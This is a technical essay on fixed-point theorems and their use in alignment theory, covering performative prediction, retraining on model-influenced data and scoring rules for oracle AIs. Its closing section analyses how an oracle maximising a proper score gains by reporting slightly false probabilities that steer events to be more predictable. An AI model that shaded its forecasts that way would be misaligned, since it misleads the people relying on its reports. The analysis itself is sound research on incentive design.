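# Fixed-point arguments in AI alignment theory: what they prove and what they leave open for trained systems

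## What fixed-point theorems prove

A fixed point of a function f is an input x that f returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Among the real numbers, the function x² has two fixed points, 0 and 1, and the function x + 1 has none. A fixed-point theorem gives conditions on a function, and on the set it maps into itself, that guarantee at least one fixed point. Economists began using these theorems around 1950 to show that games have equilibria and that markets have prices at which demand does not exceed supply.

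Alignment research uses the same theorems when an AI system's output affects what the system predicts or learns from. Suppose a traffic service announces a probability p that a bridge will jam this evening. Drivers who hear the announcement change their plans, so the true probability becomes some f(p), and the announcement is accurate only if f(p) = p. A similar problem arises when a company retrains a model on data the model has influenced, or when an agent must predict another agent that is predicting it. The Alignment Forum's tag page *Fixed Point Theorems* places most uses of these theorems in game theory and in work on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

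Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018) sorts fixed-point theorems into topological, iterative and diagonal families. The sorting matters because some theorems come with a method for finding the fixed point, while others prove only that one exists.

### Topological theorems: Brouwer and Kakutani

Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a non-empty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of all probability distributions over finitely many outcomes has both properties, which is why the theorem suits forecasts and randomised strategies.

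In one dimension, the proof uses the intermediate value theorem. Let f be continuous from [0,1] to [0,1], and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g(0) = f(0) is at least 0, and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Because g is continuous, it must equal 0 at some x in [0,1], and there f(x) = x. For the traffic service, this means that if drivers respond continuously to the announced probability, some announcement is accurate. The proof does not show how to find that announcement, and there may be more than one.

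If any one of the conditions fails, a fixed point may not exist. The function x + 1 is continuous on the real line, which is unbounded, and has no fixed point. A quarter-turn of a circle, which is not convex, moves every point. A more realistic example breaks continuity. Suppose every driver avoids the bridge if p is above one half and every driver uses it otherwise, so that f(p) = 0 for p above one half and f(p) = 1 for all other p. Then f has no fixed point, so no announcement is accurate.

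Kakutani's theorem handles this case by letting the function return a set of values. If F assigns to each point x of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset F(x) of that set, and if F has a closed graph (limits of permitted input–output pairs are themselves permitted), then some x lies in F(x). Suppose the drivers are indifferent when the announced probability is exactly one half, so that any probability of a jam from 0 to 1 is possible. Then one half belongs to F(1/2), and the announcement can be accurate, but only if the indifferent drivers split in the right proportion. The theorem gives no reason to expect that they will.

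In more than one dimension, the intermediate value theorem is not enough, and the standard proof of Brouwer's theorem uses a combinatorial result called Sperner's lemma. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) gives the proof for the simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The proof divides the simplex into small cells and labels each corner v with the number of a coordinate that f makes smaller. Such a coordinate exists unless f fixes v, because the coordinates of v and of f(v) both sum to 1. Sperner's lemma then guarantees that some cell has every label among its corners. Each coordinate therefore falls somewhere on that small cell, so by continuity no coordinate rises much anywhere in it. Since the coordinates have a constant sum, none falls much either, so f barely moves any point of the cell. Repeating this with ever finer subdivisions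 gives a sequence of such points, and by compactness some subsequence converges to a fixed point. This last step is the non-constructive one, because it supplies no rule for picking the subsequence.

Several central constructions in alignment theory rest on this family of theorems. Garrabrant's examples include reflective oracles, built with Kakutani's theorem, and logical inductors, built with Brouwer's, both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. Garrabrant also lists the best-known application outside alignment, Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, but complains that these equilibria are not unique, are hard to compute, and feel arbitrary. The alignment constructions may have the same problems because they use the same kind of existence proof.

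### Iterative theorems: Banach and Knaster–Tarski

Banach's theorem asks for more and gives much more. A contraction is a function that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor below 1. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, write the factor as 1 − γ, with γ above 0:

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ (1 − γ) · d(x, y) for all x and y,

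where d measures distance. If the space is complete (any sequence whose members bunch together has a limit in the space) and not empty, then f has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application of f converges to it from any start.

The fixed point is unique because if x and y were both fixed, the distance between f(x) and f(y) would equal the distance between x and y, which satisfies the inequality only if that distance is 0. By the same inequality, each application of f multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by at most 1 − γ, so reaching a point that f moves by no more than ε takes on the order of (1/γ) log(1/ε) steps.

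Suppose the bridge responds according to f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a contraction with γ = 0.2. The service first announces 0, then each evening announces the probability that its last announcement produced. Its announcements go through 0.9, 0.18, 0.756 and 0.295, overshooting by less each time, and converge to 0.5. They come within 0.001 of it after 28 steps. A contraction with γ = 0.001 could need about 6,200 steps to get that close. Yannakakis points out that in many problems of interest γ is exponentially small in the size of the problem, which makes the guaranteed procedure too slow to be practical.

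At γ = 0 the guarantee disappears. The function is then non-expansive, meaning that it never moves points farther apart but need not bring them closer together. On a cube, Brouwer's theorem still ensures that it has a fixed point, as Chen and colleagues note, but there may be more than one. Even if the fixed point is unique, iteration may not reach it. If f(p) = 1 − p, the only accurate announcement is 0.5, but a service that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

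The contraction condition is, in one sense, less demanding than it looks. In *On the Complexity of Finding Fixed Points for Set-Valued Contractions*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) call Banach's theorem the "cleanest possible certificate" of convergence and recall its converse, which says that if iteration converges to a unique fixed point from every starting point, the function is a contraction under some measure of distance. Their example is a standard optimisation method that adjusts one coordinate at a time. The method always converges, but one full round of adjustments can move points further apart in ordinary distance. In a distance fitted to the problem, every round brings them closer together. Failing the contraction test in the obvious distance therefore does not show that a process diverges, but the right distance may be hard to find without already knowing that the process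 converges.

Many update rules also leave some choices unspecified, such as the order of the data or how to break ties, so they allow a set of possible results. By Nadler's theorem, a set-valued contraction on a complete metric space has a fixed point if its values are non-empty, closed and bounded sets. But the fixed point may not be unique, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong stress. For example, a rule that permits every value in [0,1] at every point in [0,1] is a contraction because its sets are all identical, and every point is fixed.

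The Knaster–Tarski theorem uses order instead of distance. It applies to a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, such as the interval [0,1]. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) states that if f is order-preserving, so that a larger input never gives a smaller output, its fixed points form a non-empty complete lattice. This means f has a least and a greatest fixed point, even if it is not continuous.

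A forecast of a bank run can have more than one accurate value, because a higher announced probability frightens more depositors. Suppose the true probability of a run is 0.1 when the announced probability is below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. Then 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate announcements. Iteration reaches 0.1 if it starts from 0 and 0.9 if it starts from 1.

In some problems only one of the fixed points is the answer. Yannakakis gives the extinction of a population as an example. If each individual leaves no offspring with probability 1/4 and two with probability 3/4, the probability x that a line starting from one individual dies out satisfies x = 1/4 + (3/4)x². The solutions are 1/3 and 1, and the extinction probability is the least fixed point, 1/3. Iteration from 0 converges to it, starting with 0.25, 0.297 and 0.316. Iteration from 1 stays at 1, which is a fixed point but not the extinction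 probability.

Iterating from the bottom can also fail to reach a fixed point, even in the limit of an infinite sequence. For example, let f(x) = 1/4 + x/2 for x below 1/2, and f(x) = 1 for x from 1/2 upwards. Iteration from 0 approaches 1/2, which is not a fixed point. Applying f to that limit gives 1, the only fixed point. Garrabrant therefore describes the procedure as transfinite iteration, and cites Kleene's theorem for the case where a form of continuity makes one ordinary infinite sequence enough.

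### Diagonal theorems: Lawvere and the diagonal lemma

The third family uses neither distance nor order. Its device is to apply something to itself.

Suppose a list, with entries indexed by a set A, contains every function from A to some set X. Write φₐ for the entry at index a, and let f be any function from X to X. Let g(a) = f(φₐ(a)), so g applies entry a to its own index and then applies f to the result. Since g is a function from A to X, it must be on the list at some index c. Then g(c) = f(φ_c(c)) = f(g(c)), so g(c) is a fixed point of f. This argument is the core of Lawvere's theorem. The full theorem is stated in category theory, where "every function" becomes every map of the kind the setting allows, such as every computable function.

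The theorem is often used in reverse, to show that a list cannot exist. Negation, which swaps true and false, has no fixed point, so no list indexed by A can contain every true-or-false function on A. Milewski (2019), in *fixed points and diagonal arguments*, traces Cantor's diagonal argument, Russell's paradox, Turing's halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to negation's lack of a fixed point. When a suitable list does exist, the theorem's proof constructs a fixed point. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gives as one corollary that any programming language has a program that prints its own source code.

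The corollary that matters most for alignment theory is the diagonal lemma. Take a formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic, and give every formula a code number. The lemma: for any formula P(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence S such that the system proves "S if and only if P holds of the code number of S". In outline:

1. Let diag(n) be the code number of the sentence that results from putting the number n into the formula with code number n. Arithmetic can express this function.
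2. Let B(x) be the formula P(diag(x)), and let m be its code number.
3. Let S be the sentence B(m). Written out, S is P(diag(m)). But diag(m) is the code number of B(m), which is S.

So S is a fixed point, up to provable equivalence, of the operation that turns a sentence into the claim that the sentence has property P. Choosing a suitable P gives Löb's theorem, which much of the work on agents' trust in their own reasoning depends on.

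The three families are not obviously a single theorem. At MIRI's suggestion, McCallum examined whether Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's, and found that it does not follow directly, because no topological space can supply the list that the argument needs, even for the interval [0,1]. A generalised form of Lawvere's theorem does yield Brouwer's, but the construction is much more elaborate.

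| Theorem | Assumes | Exists? | Unique? | Procedure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | continuous function on a compact convex set | yes | not in general | none in the theorem | none |
| Kakutani | closed graph, non-empty convex values, compact convex set | yes | not in general | none in the theorem | none |
| Banach | contraction on a complete space | yes | yes | iterate from anywhere | order of (1/γ) log(1/ε) steps |
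| Knaster–Tarski | order-preserving function on a complete lattice | yes | no, but a least and a greatest exist | iterate from the bottom or the top | none; may outlast any infinite sequence |
| Lawvere | a list containing every map from A to X | yes, for every f on X | not in general | self-application | direct construction |

### Approximate fixed points

In practice people compute approximations. An approximate fixed point is an input that f moves by no more than a small amount ε, but it need not be near an exact fixed point.

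An approximate fixed point can be far from any true fixed point. For example, the function f(x) = 0.99x + 0.01 on [0,1] moves 0 by only 0.01, so 0 is an approximate fixed point for ε = 0.01, but the only true fixed point is 1, at the other end of the interval. Iteration from 0 converges to 1, but it takes 459 steps to come within 0.01, and no step is longer than 0.01. An engineer who stopped iterating once updates were that small would therefore stop at the first step, far from the fixed point.

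If f is a contraction with factor 1 − γ, the distance it moves a point limits how far that point can be from the fixed point. If f moves x by r, then the distance D from x to the fixed point is at most r + (1 − γ)D, which rearranges to D ≤ r/γ. In the example, r and γ are both 0.01, so the bound is 1, which is also the actual distance. No such bound holds in general for maps that are not contractions. *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (2024) proves that no algorithm that can only evaluate the function can get close to an exact fixed point for every non-expansive map of the square.

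Yannakakis calls finding a point that f hardly moves the "almost" problem, and finding a point close to an exact fixed point the "near" problem. For the extinction problem, iterating from 0 quickly solves the "almost" problem, but the resulting point is of no use for estimating the extinction probabilities. The search for a cell with all its labels, as in the proof of Brouwer's theorem, has the same weakness, because the cell it finds can lie far from every exact fixed point. f can also move a point close to a fixed point a long way, but only if f is steep. If f can stretch distances a thousandfold, it may move a point that lies 0.001 from a fixed point by about 1.

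### Five questions for a fixed-point argument

Arguments in alignment theory that appeal to a fixed point differ mainly in how many of these questions they answer.

1. Does a fixed point exist? This requires a definite function on a definite set, and a check of the theorem's conditions. The drivers who all switch at one half show how a plausible response can fail them.
2. Is it unique? If it is not, something other than the theorem has to select one.
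3. Can it be computed? A comment under Garrabrant's post mentions a computable continuous function from the square to itself that has no computable fixed point, and many fixed points that are computable in principle are too expensive to find.
4. Does the learning process reach it? Training follows its own dynamics, which may cycle, stall, or head for a different fixed point from the one in the proof.
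5. Is it a good place to be? The forecast of 0.9 for a bank run is as accurate as the forecast of 0.1, and much worse for the depositors. The Alignment Forum page lists a post by Stuart Armstrong whose title puts the worry without hedging: "Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad".

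## Retraining a model on data it has changed

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. A forecast from a respected source changes what people buy, sell and invest, and so alters the outcome it was meant to predict. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Morgenstern thought the problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

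Two papers replied in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which cannot affect events, from a public one, which can. Let R(p) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes p. If R is continuous and the outcomes are bounded, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some public forecast is correct, meaning R(p) = p, as it does for the traffic service. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the difficulty of social prediction lies in making the private prediction, and that publishing it adds no further difficulty in principle.

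That conclusion assumes the forecaster knows R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster without this knowledge may never find the correct forecast, even though it exists. Small errors can matter too. Palacio-Vera cites a 1964 model of farm prices by Rothschild in which the market settles if and only if the public forecast is perfect.

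A correct public prediction is also less certain to exist than the 1954 papers suggest, because the theorem's conditions can fail in ordinary economic models. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in a market model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

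### Stable models and optimal models

The 1954 papers gave no procedure for finding the correct forecast. Companies that use machine learning already collect new data and retrain their models, and this procedure might find it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when retraining leads to a model that fits the data it produces.

In this framework, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once somebody deploys the model. The function D, called the distribution map, describes how the data depend on the model. For example, if a bank's model gives an applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The framework assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. This leaves out customers who remember earlier models, although later researchers have extended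 the theory to such cases.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. There are then two ways for a model to be best:

- θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ).
- θ is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower average loss on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ).

The performative risk of a model θ is its average loss on D(θ), the data that results from deploying it. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Let G(θ) be the model that fits D(θ) best. Repeated retraining replaces θ with G(θ), then with G(G(θ)), and so on. A stable model is a fixed point of G, which means that retraining leaves it unchanged.

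A company can test whether its model is stable by retraining on the data it already has and seeing whether the model changes. This test does not show whether the model is optimal, because the data another model would produce do not exist until someone deploys that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs.

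Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the existing bias and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The model predicts 1/2 + θX. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. When X is +1, it predicts heads with probability 0.75, which is the true probability. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and predicts 0.833, although the true probability is then 0.767. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, so its loss is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model.

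This gap could not arise in the 1954 setting, because a correct forecast there equals the outcome and leaves no error to reduce. A machine-learning model usually has some error, because outcomes are noisy or the model is too simple, and the amount of error can depend on which model is in use.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
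- Smoothness, β. If a data point or the parameters move by d, the gradient of the loss changes by at most βd.
- Strong convexity, γ. As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)x².

Let ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ.

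The proof shows that G is a contraction. For two models θ and φ, let a = G(θ) and b = G(φ) be the results of retraining after each. The proof compares the gradient of the average loss at b on the two sets of data.

1. On D(φ) the gradient at b is zero, because b is the best fit to D(φ).
2. Replacing D(φ) with D(θ) changes that gradient by at most β times the distance between the distributions, which is at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
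3. On D(θ) the best fit is a, so strong convexity makes the gradient at b at least γ‖a − b‖.

Together these give γ‖a − b‖ ≤ βε‖θ − φ‖, or

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

Banach's theorem then supplies the unique fixed point and the rate. (If a best fit lies on the edge of the permitted set, an inequality replaces the zero in the first step and the result is the same.)

In the simplest case, the model is a single number x in [0,1]. Deploying x makes the outcome g(x), and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Retraining then moves x to g(x), or to the nearer end of the interval if g(x) falls outside it. For this loss, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is the steepness of g.

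Suppose g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. This could describe a video platform that displays a video more prominently when it predicts a longer watch time, which increases the watch time. Here ρ = 0.5. Retraining from an initial prediction of 0 gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625. Each round halves the distance to the fixed point, 0.6, so the predictions converge to it.

Now suppose that g(x) = 1.1 − 1.2x, so that a higher prediction lowers the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road after a traffic warning. The stable prediction is 0.5, but ρ is 1.2. Retraining from 0.6 gives 0.38, 0.644 and 0.327. Each prediction is 1.2 times as far from 0.5 as the last, and on the opposite side. At the ninth retraining g(x) falls below 0, so the company deploys 0, and after that the predictions alternate between 1 and 0.

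This example has a stable model, even though retraining moves away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the set of parameters is compact. Under these conditions, the best fits to any given distribution form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires. Convergence requires much stronger conditions. But Farina and Perdomo note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding a stable model can be computationally intractable when ρ > 1. They avoid the problem by randomising over several models.

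### Smaller steps and penalties

The second example converges if the company moves only halfway to the new best fit each time. The update becomes x → 0.55 − 0.1x, and from 0.6 the model goes to 0.49, 0.501 and then 0.4999. Gradient descent also takes partial steps. Perdomo and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges when the model is redeployed after every step, but only for small ε, so their theorem does not cover this example.

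Half steps work here because full steps overshoot, but half steps do not help when the feedback pushes the model further in the direction it is already moving. If g(x) = 1.5x − 0.25, the prediction 0.5 is again stable, but full retraining multiplies any distance from it by 1.5 and half steps multiply it by 1.25. No step size brings the model back to 0.5. Retraining takes a model that starts just above 0.5 to 1, and one that starts just below it to 0. These two predictions are also stable, because the best fit cannot go below 0 or above 1.

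Another remedy is to penalise large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes whose average is αs + bh, where h is the current prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s is a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. If the company adds δ times the squared prediction to the squared loss, retraining becomes

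h → (αs + bh)/(1 + δ).

This converges if the size of b is below 1 + δ, so for feedback of any strength, a large enough penalty ensures convergence. In the earlier theorem, the penalty raises γ from 2 to 2(1 + δ), which lowers ρ.

The penalty moves the fixed point, whereas smaller steps do not. With g(x) = 1.1 − 1.2x and δ = 1, retraining converges to 0.344, but deploying 0.344 produces an outcome of 0.688, twice the prediction. Hardt's convergence result is still useful if only the ranking matters. When the feedback is equally strong for every video, the limit is proportional to s, so a platform can rank its videos correctly even if it predicts their watch times wrongly. If the strength of the feedback varies between videos, the ranking can be wrong too.

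In the linear case, Hardt also shows how to find the stable model from three successive models, without waiting for convergence. The sequence 0.6, 0.38, 0.644 falls by 0.22 and then rises by 0.264, which gives b = −0.264/0.22 = −1.2. The part of the outcome that does not depend on the model is then 0.38 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.1, and the stable prediction is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5. The method works even though retraining diverges, but it requires the response to be linear and not to change over time.

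### How far the convergence theorem reaches

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions is dropped. The failure without strong convexity is the most surprising, because it can happen even when the model barely affects the data. Let θ lie in [−1,1], let the outcome y equal εθ, and let the loss be βyθ, with ε and β positive. The only stable model is 0. If the current model is positive, so is the outcome, and the best fit is −1. If the current model is negative, the best fit is 1. Retraining from anywhere except 0 alternates between −1 and 1, however small ε is.

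Requiring strong convexity is a serious restriction in practice. Farina and Perdomo note that the squared loss and the log loss of a linear model, the two most common losses in machine learning, are not strongly convex at every data point unless the company adds a penalty. The loss of a neural network generally isn't either, so the theorem does not apply directly to neural networks.

The theorem also assumes that the company sees the whole distribution at every round. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on finite samples comes close to the stable model with high probability, but the number of samples needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features. Later work reduced the number of samples needed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one data point at a time. If ρ is below 1 and the steps shrink at a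 suitable rate, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of updates.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of credit scoring. They used real records of loan applicants and assumed that applicants would change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. The parameter ε set how far applicants could change these features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Because the applicants' response was simulated, the experiment confirms the behaviour of the mathematics but does not show how strongly real borrowers respond to a scoring model.

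Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey describes a related result for generative models that train on their own output. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that retraining these models converges if the share of generated data in the training set is small enough.

### How good the stable model is

Convergence does not guarantee that the stable model is a good one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data and γ is again the strong convexity of the loss. Stable and optimal models therefore nearly coincide when the model has little influence on the data, but the bound may be too loose to be useful when its influence is larger.

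The first linear example shows this if the outcome is a yes-or-no event with probability g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. Retraining still converges to 0.6, because under squared loss the best fit is the probability of the event. The forecast of 0.6 is accurate and has a loss of 0.24. But a forecaster who always announces 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and has a loss of 0.2, the lowest possible. The stable and optimal forecasts are 0.4 apart, and the theorem's bound on that distance is 1, the length of the whole interval.

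Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain such cases by separating learning from steering. Learning means fitting the data that exist now, and steering means changing the data to make them easier to fit. In the example, announcing 1 fits the data produced by the 0.6 forecast less well than announcing 0.6 does, with a loss of 0.4. But announcing 1 also changes the data, which cuts its loss to 0.2. Retraining never produces this improvement, because each round compares models on data that the previous model produced.

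### A response with no stable model

The response is continuous in all the examples so far, but Perdomo and colleagues also give one in which it jumps, as it does when the drivers all switch routes at one half. The model is again a number θ in [0,1] with squared loss. The outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 if θ is above 1/2, and Farina and Perdomo complete the example by setting it to 1 at exactly 1/2. No model is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

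The optimal model predicts 1/2, which leads to an outcome of 1 and a loss of 1/4. But it is not stable, because a company that deployed it and looked at the resulting data would want to move to 1. Moving only halfway each time does not produce a stable model either, because the predictions end up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. Smaller steps bring these two values closer to 1/2 but never create a fixed point.

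Jumps like this can arise whenever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. An earlier study of Wisconsin schools found that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. A small change in a prediction can therefore cause a large change in the outcome, and no finite ε describes the response.

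### Forecasts that are accurate and useless

If a forecaster randomises, the response to the forecast does not need to be continuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returns to Morgenstern's question and proves that calibrated forecasts always exist and that a computer can find them efficiently.

A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction v of the cases that receive a forecast of v. Perdomo uses a more general requirement. A test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. If c is always 1, the test checks that forecasts are right on average. If c is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, it checks that they are right on average for smokers.

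One algorithm that passes such tests chooses each forecast using a weighted sum of its past errors, where an error is the outcome minus the forecast. For a candidate forecast p, the sum S(p) gives more weight to errors from cases that resemble the present one and from forecasts close to p. A positive S(p) means that forecasts like p have tended to be too low. If S(1) is at least 0, the algorithm announces 1. If S(0) is at most 0, it announces 0. Otherwise S changes sign between 0 and 1, and the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval to find a p with S(p) = 0, which it announces.

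Whatever happens next, the new error cannot reinforce the errors already accumulated. Over n rounds the accumulated error therefore grows only in proportion to √n, and the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Each round produces a rule for turning features into forecasts. For new cases, the forecaster picks one of the n rules at random.

This argument, like Simon's, uses the intermediate value theorem, but applies it to S instead of R. The forecaster constructs S and can make it continuous, so the public's response does not have to be continuous. The forecaster also does not have to know the response in advance, which answers Palacio-Vera's objection to the 1954 results. The proof assumes that forecasts change only the outcomes and not people's features, that outcomes are bounded, and that the response to a given forecast stays the same over time.

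Perdomo then shows that for yes-or-no events and squared loss, a forecaster is also performatively stable if it passes the right tests, meaning that the outcomes look as if they were drawn from the forecast probabilities. If the outcomes really were drawn from those probabilities, no other forecast would have a lower expected squared loss. So none of the alternatives covered by the tests does noticeably better on the data that these forecasts produce.

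Such forecasts can still be about as bad as possible. In Perdomo's counterexample, people have no features, and the probability of the event when the forecaster announces p is

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

No single forecast is correct, since each one misses by 0.01. But suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin and announces either 0.5 or 0.5 + α, where α is tiny. After the first announcement the event has probability 0.51, and after the second it has probability 0.49 + α. The two errors cancel, so the average forecast equals the average outcome. For any test c that is continuous in the forecast, the remaining error is

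0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)),

which goes to zero as α shrinks. The limit to continuous tests matters here. Someone who separated the two announcements exactly would find that the event happens 51% of the time after a forecast of 0.5.

The randomised forecast has a loss of about 0.25, because it is always close to one half and the event happens about half the time. The worst single forecast does only slightly worse, with a loss of 0.2501. Announcing 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time and announcing 1 would make it happen 99% of the time, so either forecast would have a loss of only 0.01.

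The forecaster's own data don't show this, and it becomes apparent only when someone actually announces 0. In those data the event happens about half the time, so a constant forecast of 0 looks like a mistake, with a loss of about 0.5, twice that of the current forecast.

Minimising performative risk would avoid the uninformative forecast but would not determine which of the two extremes to choose. If the event is a student dropping out, announcing 0 prevents nearly every dropout and announcing 1 causes nearly every student to leave. Both forecasts are equally accurate, so they have the same squared loss.

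## What an oracle is rewarded for saying

An oracle AI is meant only to answer questions or make predictions, not to act. Some safety researchers favour the design because a system that only reports its beliefs might never acquire goals about outcomes. But an oracle's answers can change the events it predicts, just as the traffic service's announcements do. Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank, and let f(p) be the probability of a run after the oracle announces p. The announcement is self-consistent if f(p) = p.

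The newspaper could instead ask how likely a run would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this question is about the wrong world, because whoever asks it already knows that people will read the answer. Heitzig accepts that the answer will affect what happens, and worries about which of several self-consistent answers the oracle would pick.

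Retraining never accounts for a model's influence, but an oracle that maximises a score can compare announcements by the outcomes each would cause.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster S(p, y) for announcing p when the outcome is y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

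The rule is proper if, for every q, no announcement has a higher expected score than q itself. It is strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower expected score.

The quadratic score is S(p, y) = 1 − (y − p)², which is 1 minus the squared loss of the last section. Its expected value is

S(p, q) = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² penalises inaccuracy, and q(1 − q) penalises unpredictability. The second term is 0 if the event is certain or impossible, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at q = 1/2. If the announcement cannot affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, so the best announcement is q and the rule is strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers of language models use it, with the sign reversed, as a training loss.

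Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Without the assumption, q becomes f(p), and both penalties depend on the announcement. A slightly false announcement can then earn a better score if it makes the event easier to predict, as in the biased-coin example. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper rules can reward such manipulation for yes-or-no events, and described a simple class of rules that avoids it in Chan's model.

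### The best report is usually inaccurate

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study the problem for general responses f. They assume the oracle knows f and its designers do not, and call a report honest if it is a fixed point of f.

Suppose that when an oracle announces probability p for an event, the event's actual probability becomes f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p. This function is a contraction with fixed point 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected quadratic score of 0.76. But announcing 0.65 raises the event's probability to 0.6125 and gives an expected score of 0.76125, the highest available. The report is wrong by 0.0375, which lowers the expected score by 0.0014, but the event has become more predictable, which raises it by 0.0027.

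Calculus shows how general this is. The derivative of S(p, f(p)) with respect to p is

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f′(p),

where f′ is the slope of f. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero there, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − 1/2).

The left side is the error, which is zero only if f is flat at that point or the report is exactly one half. So a self-consistent report can be the best one only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for every twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report that gives every outcome nonzero probability is both self-consistent and best.

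Could some clever rule at least reward honesty when f is a contraction? They prove that none does in every case. Let G(p) = S(p, p) be the score for an honest report. For each fixed report, the expected score is a straight line as a function of q, and G is the maximum of all these lines, so it is convex. It is strictly convex if the rule is strictly proper. Now take any p* strictly between 0 and 1 and consider the response

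f(p) = (1 − a)p + ap*.

If a is 0, every report is self-consistent, and by strict convexity some other report p′ has a higher honest score than p*. If a is slightly above 0, f is a contraction and p* is its only fixed point. But the score for reporting p′ changes continuously with a, so it is still higher than the score for p* when a is small enough.

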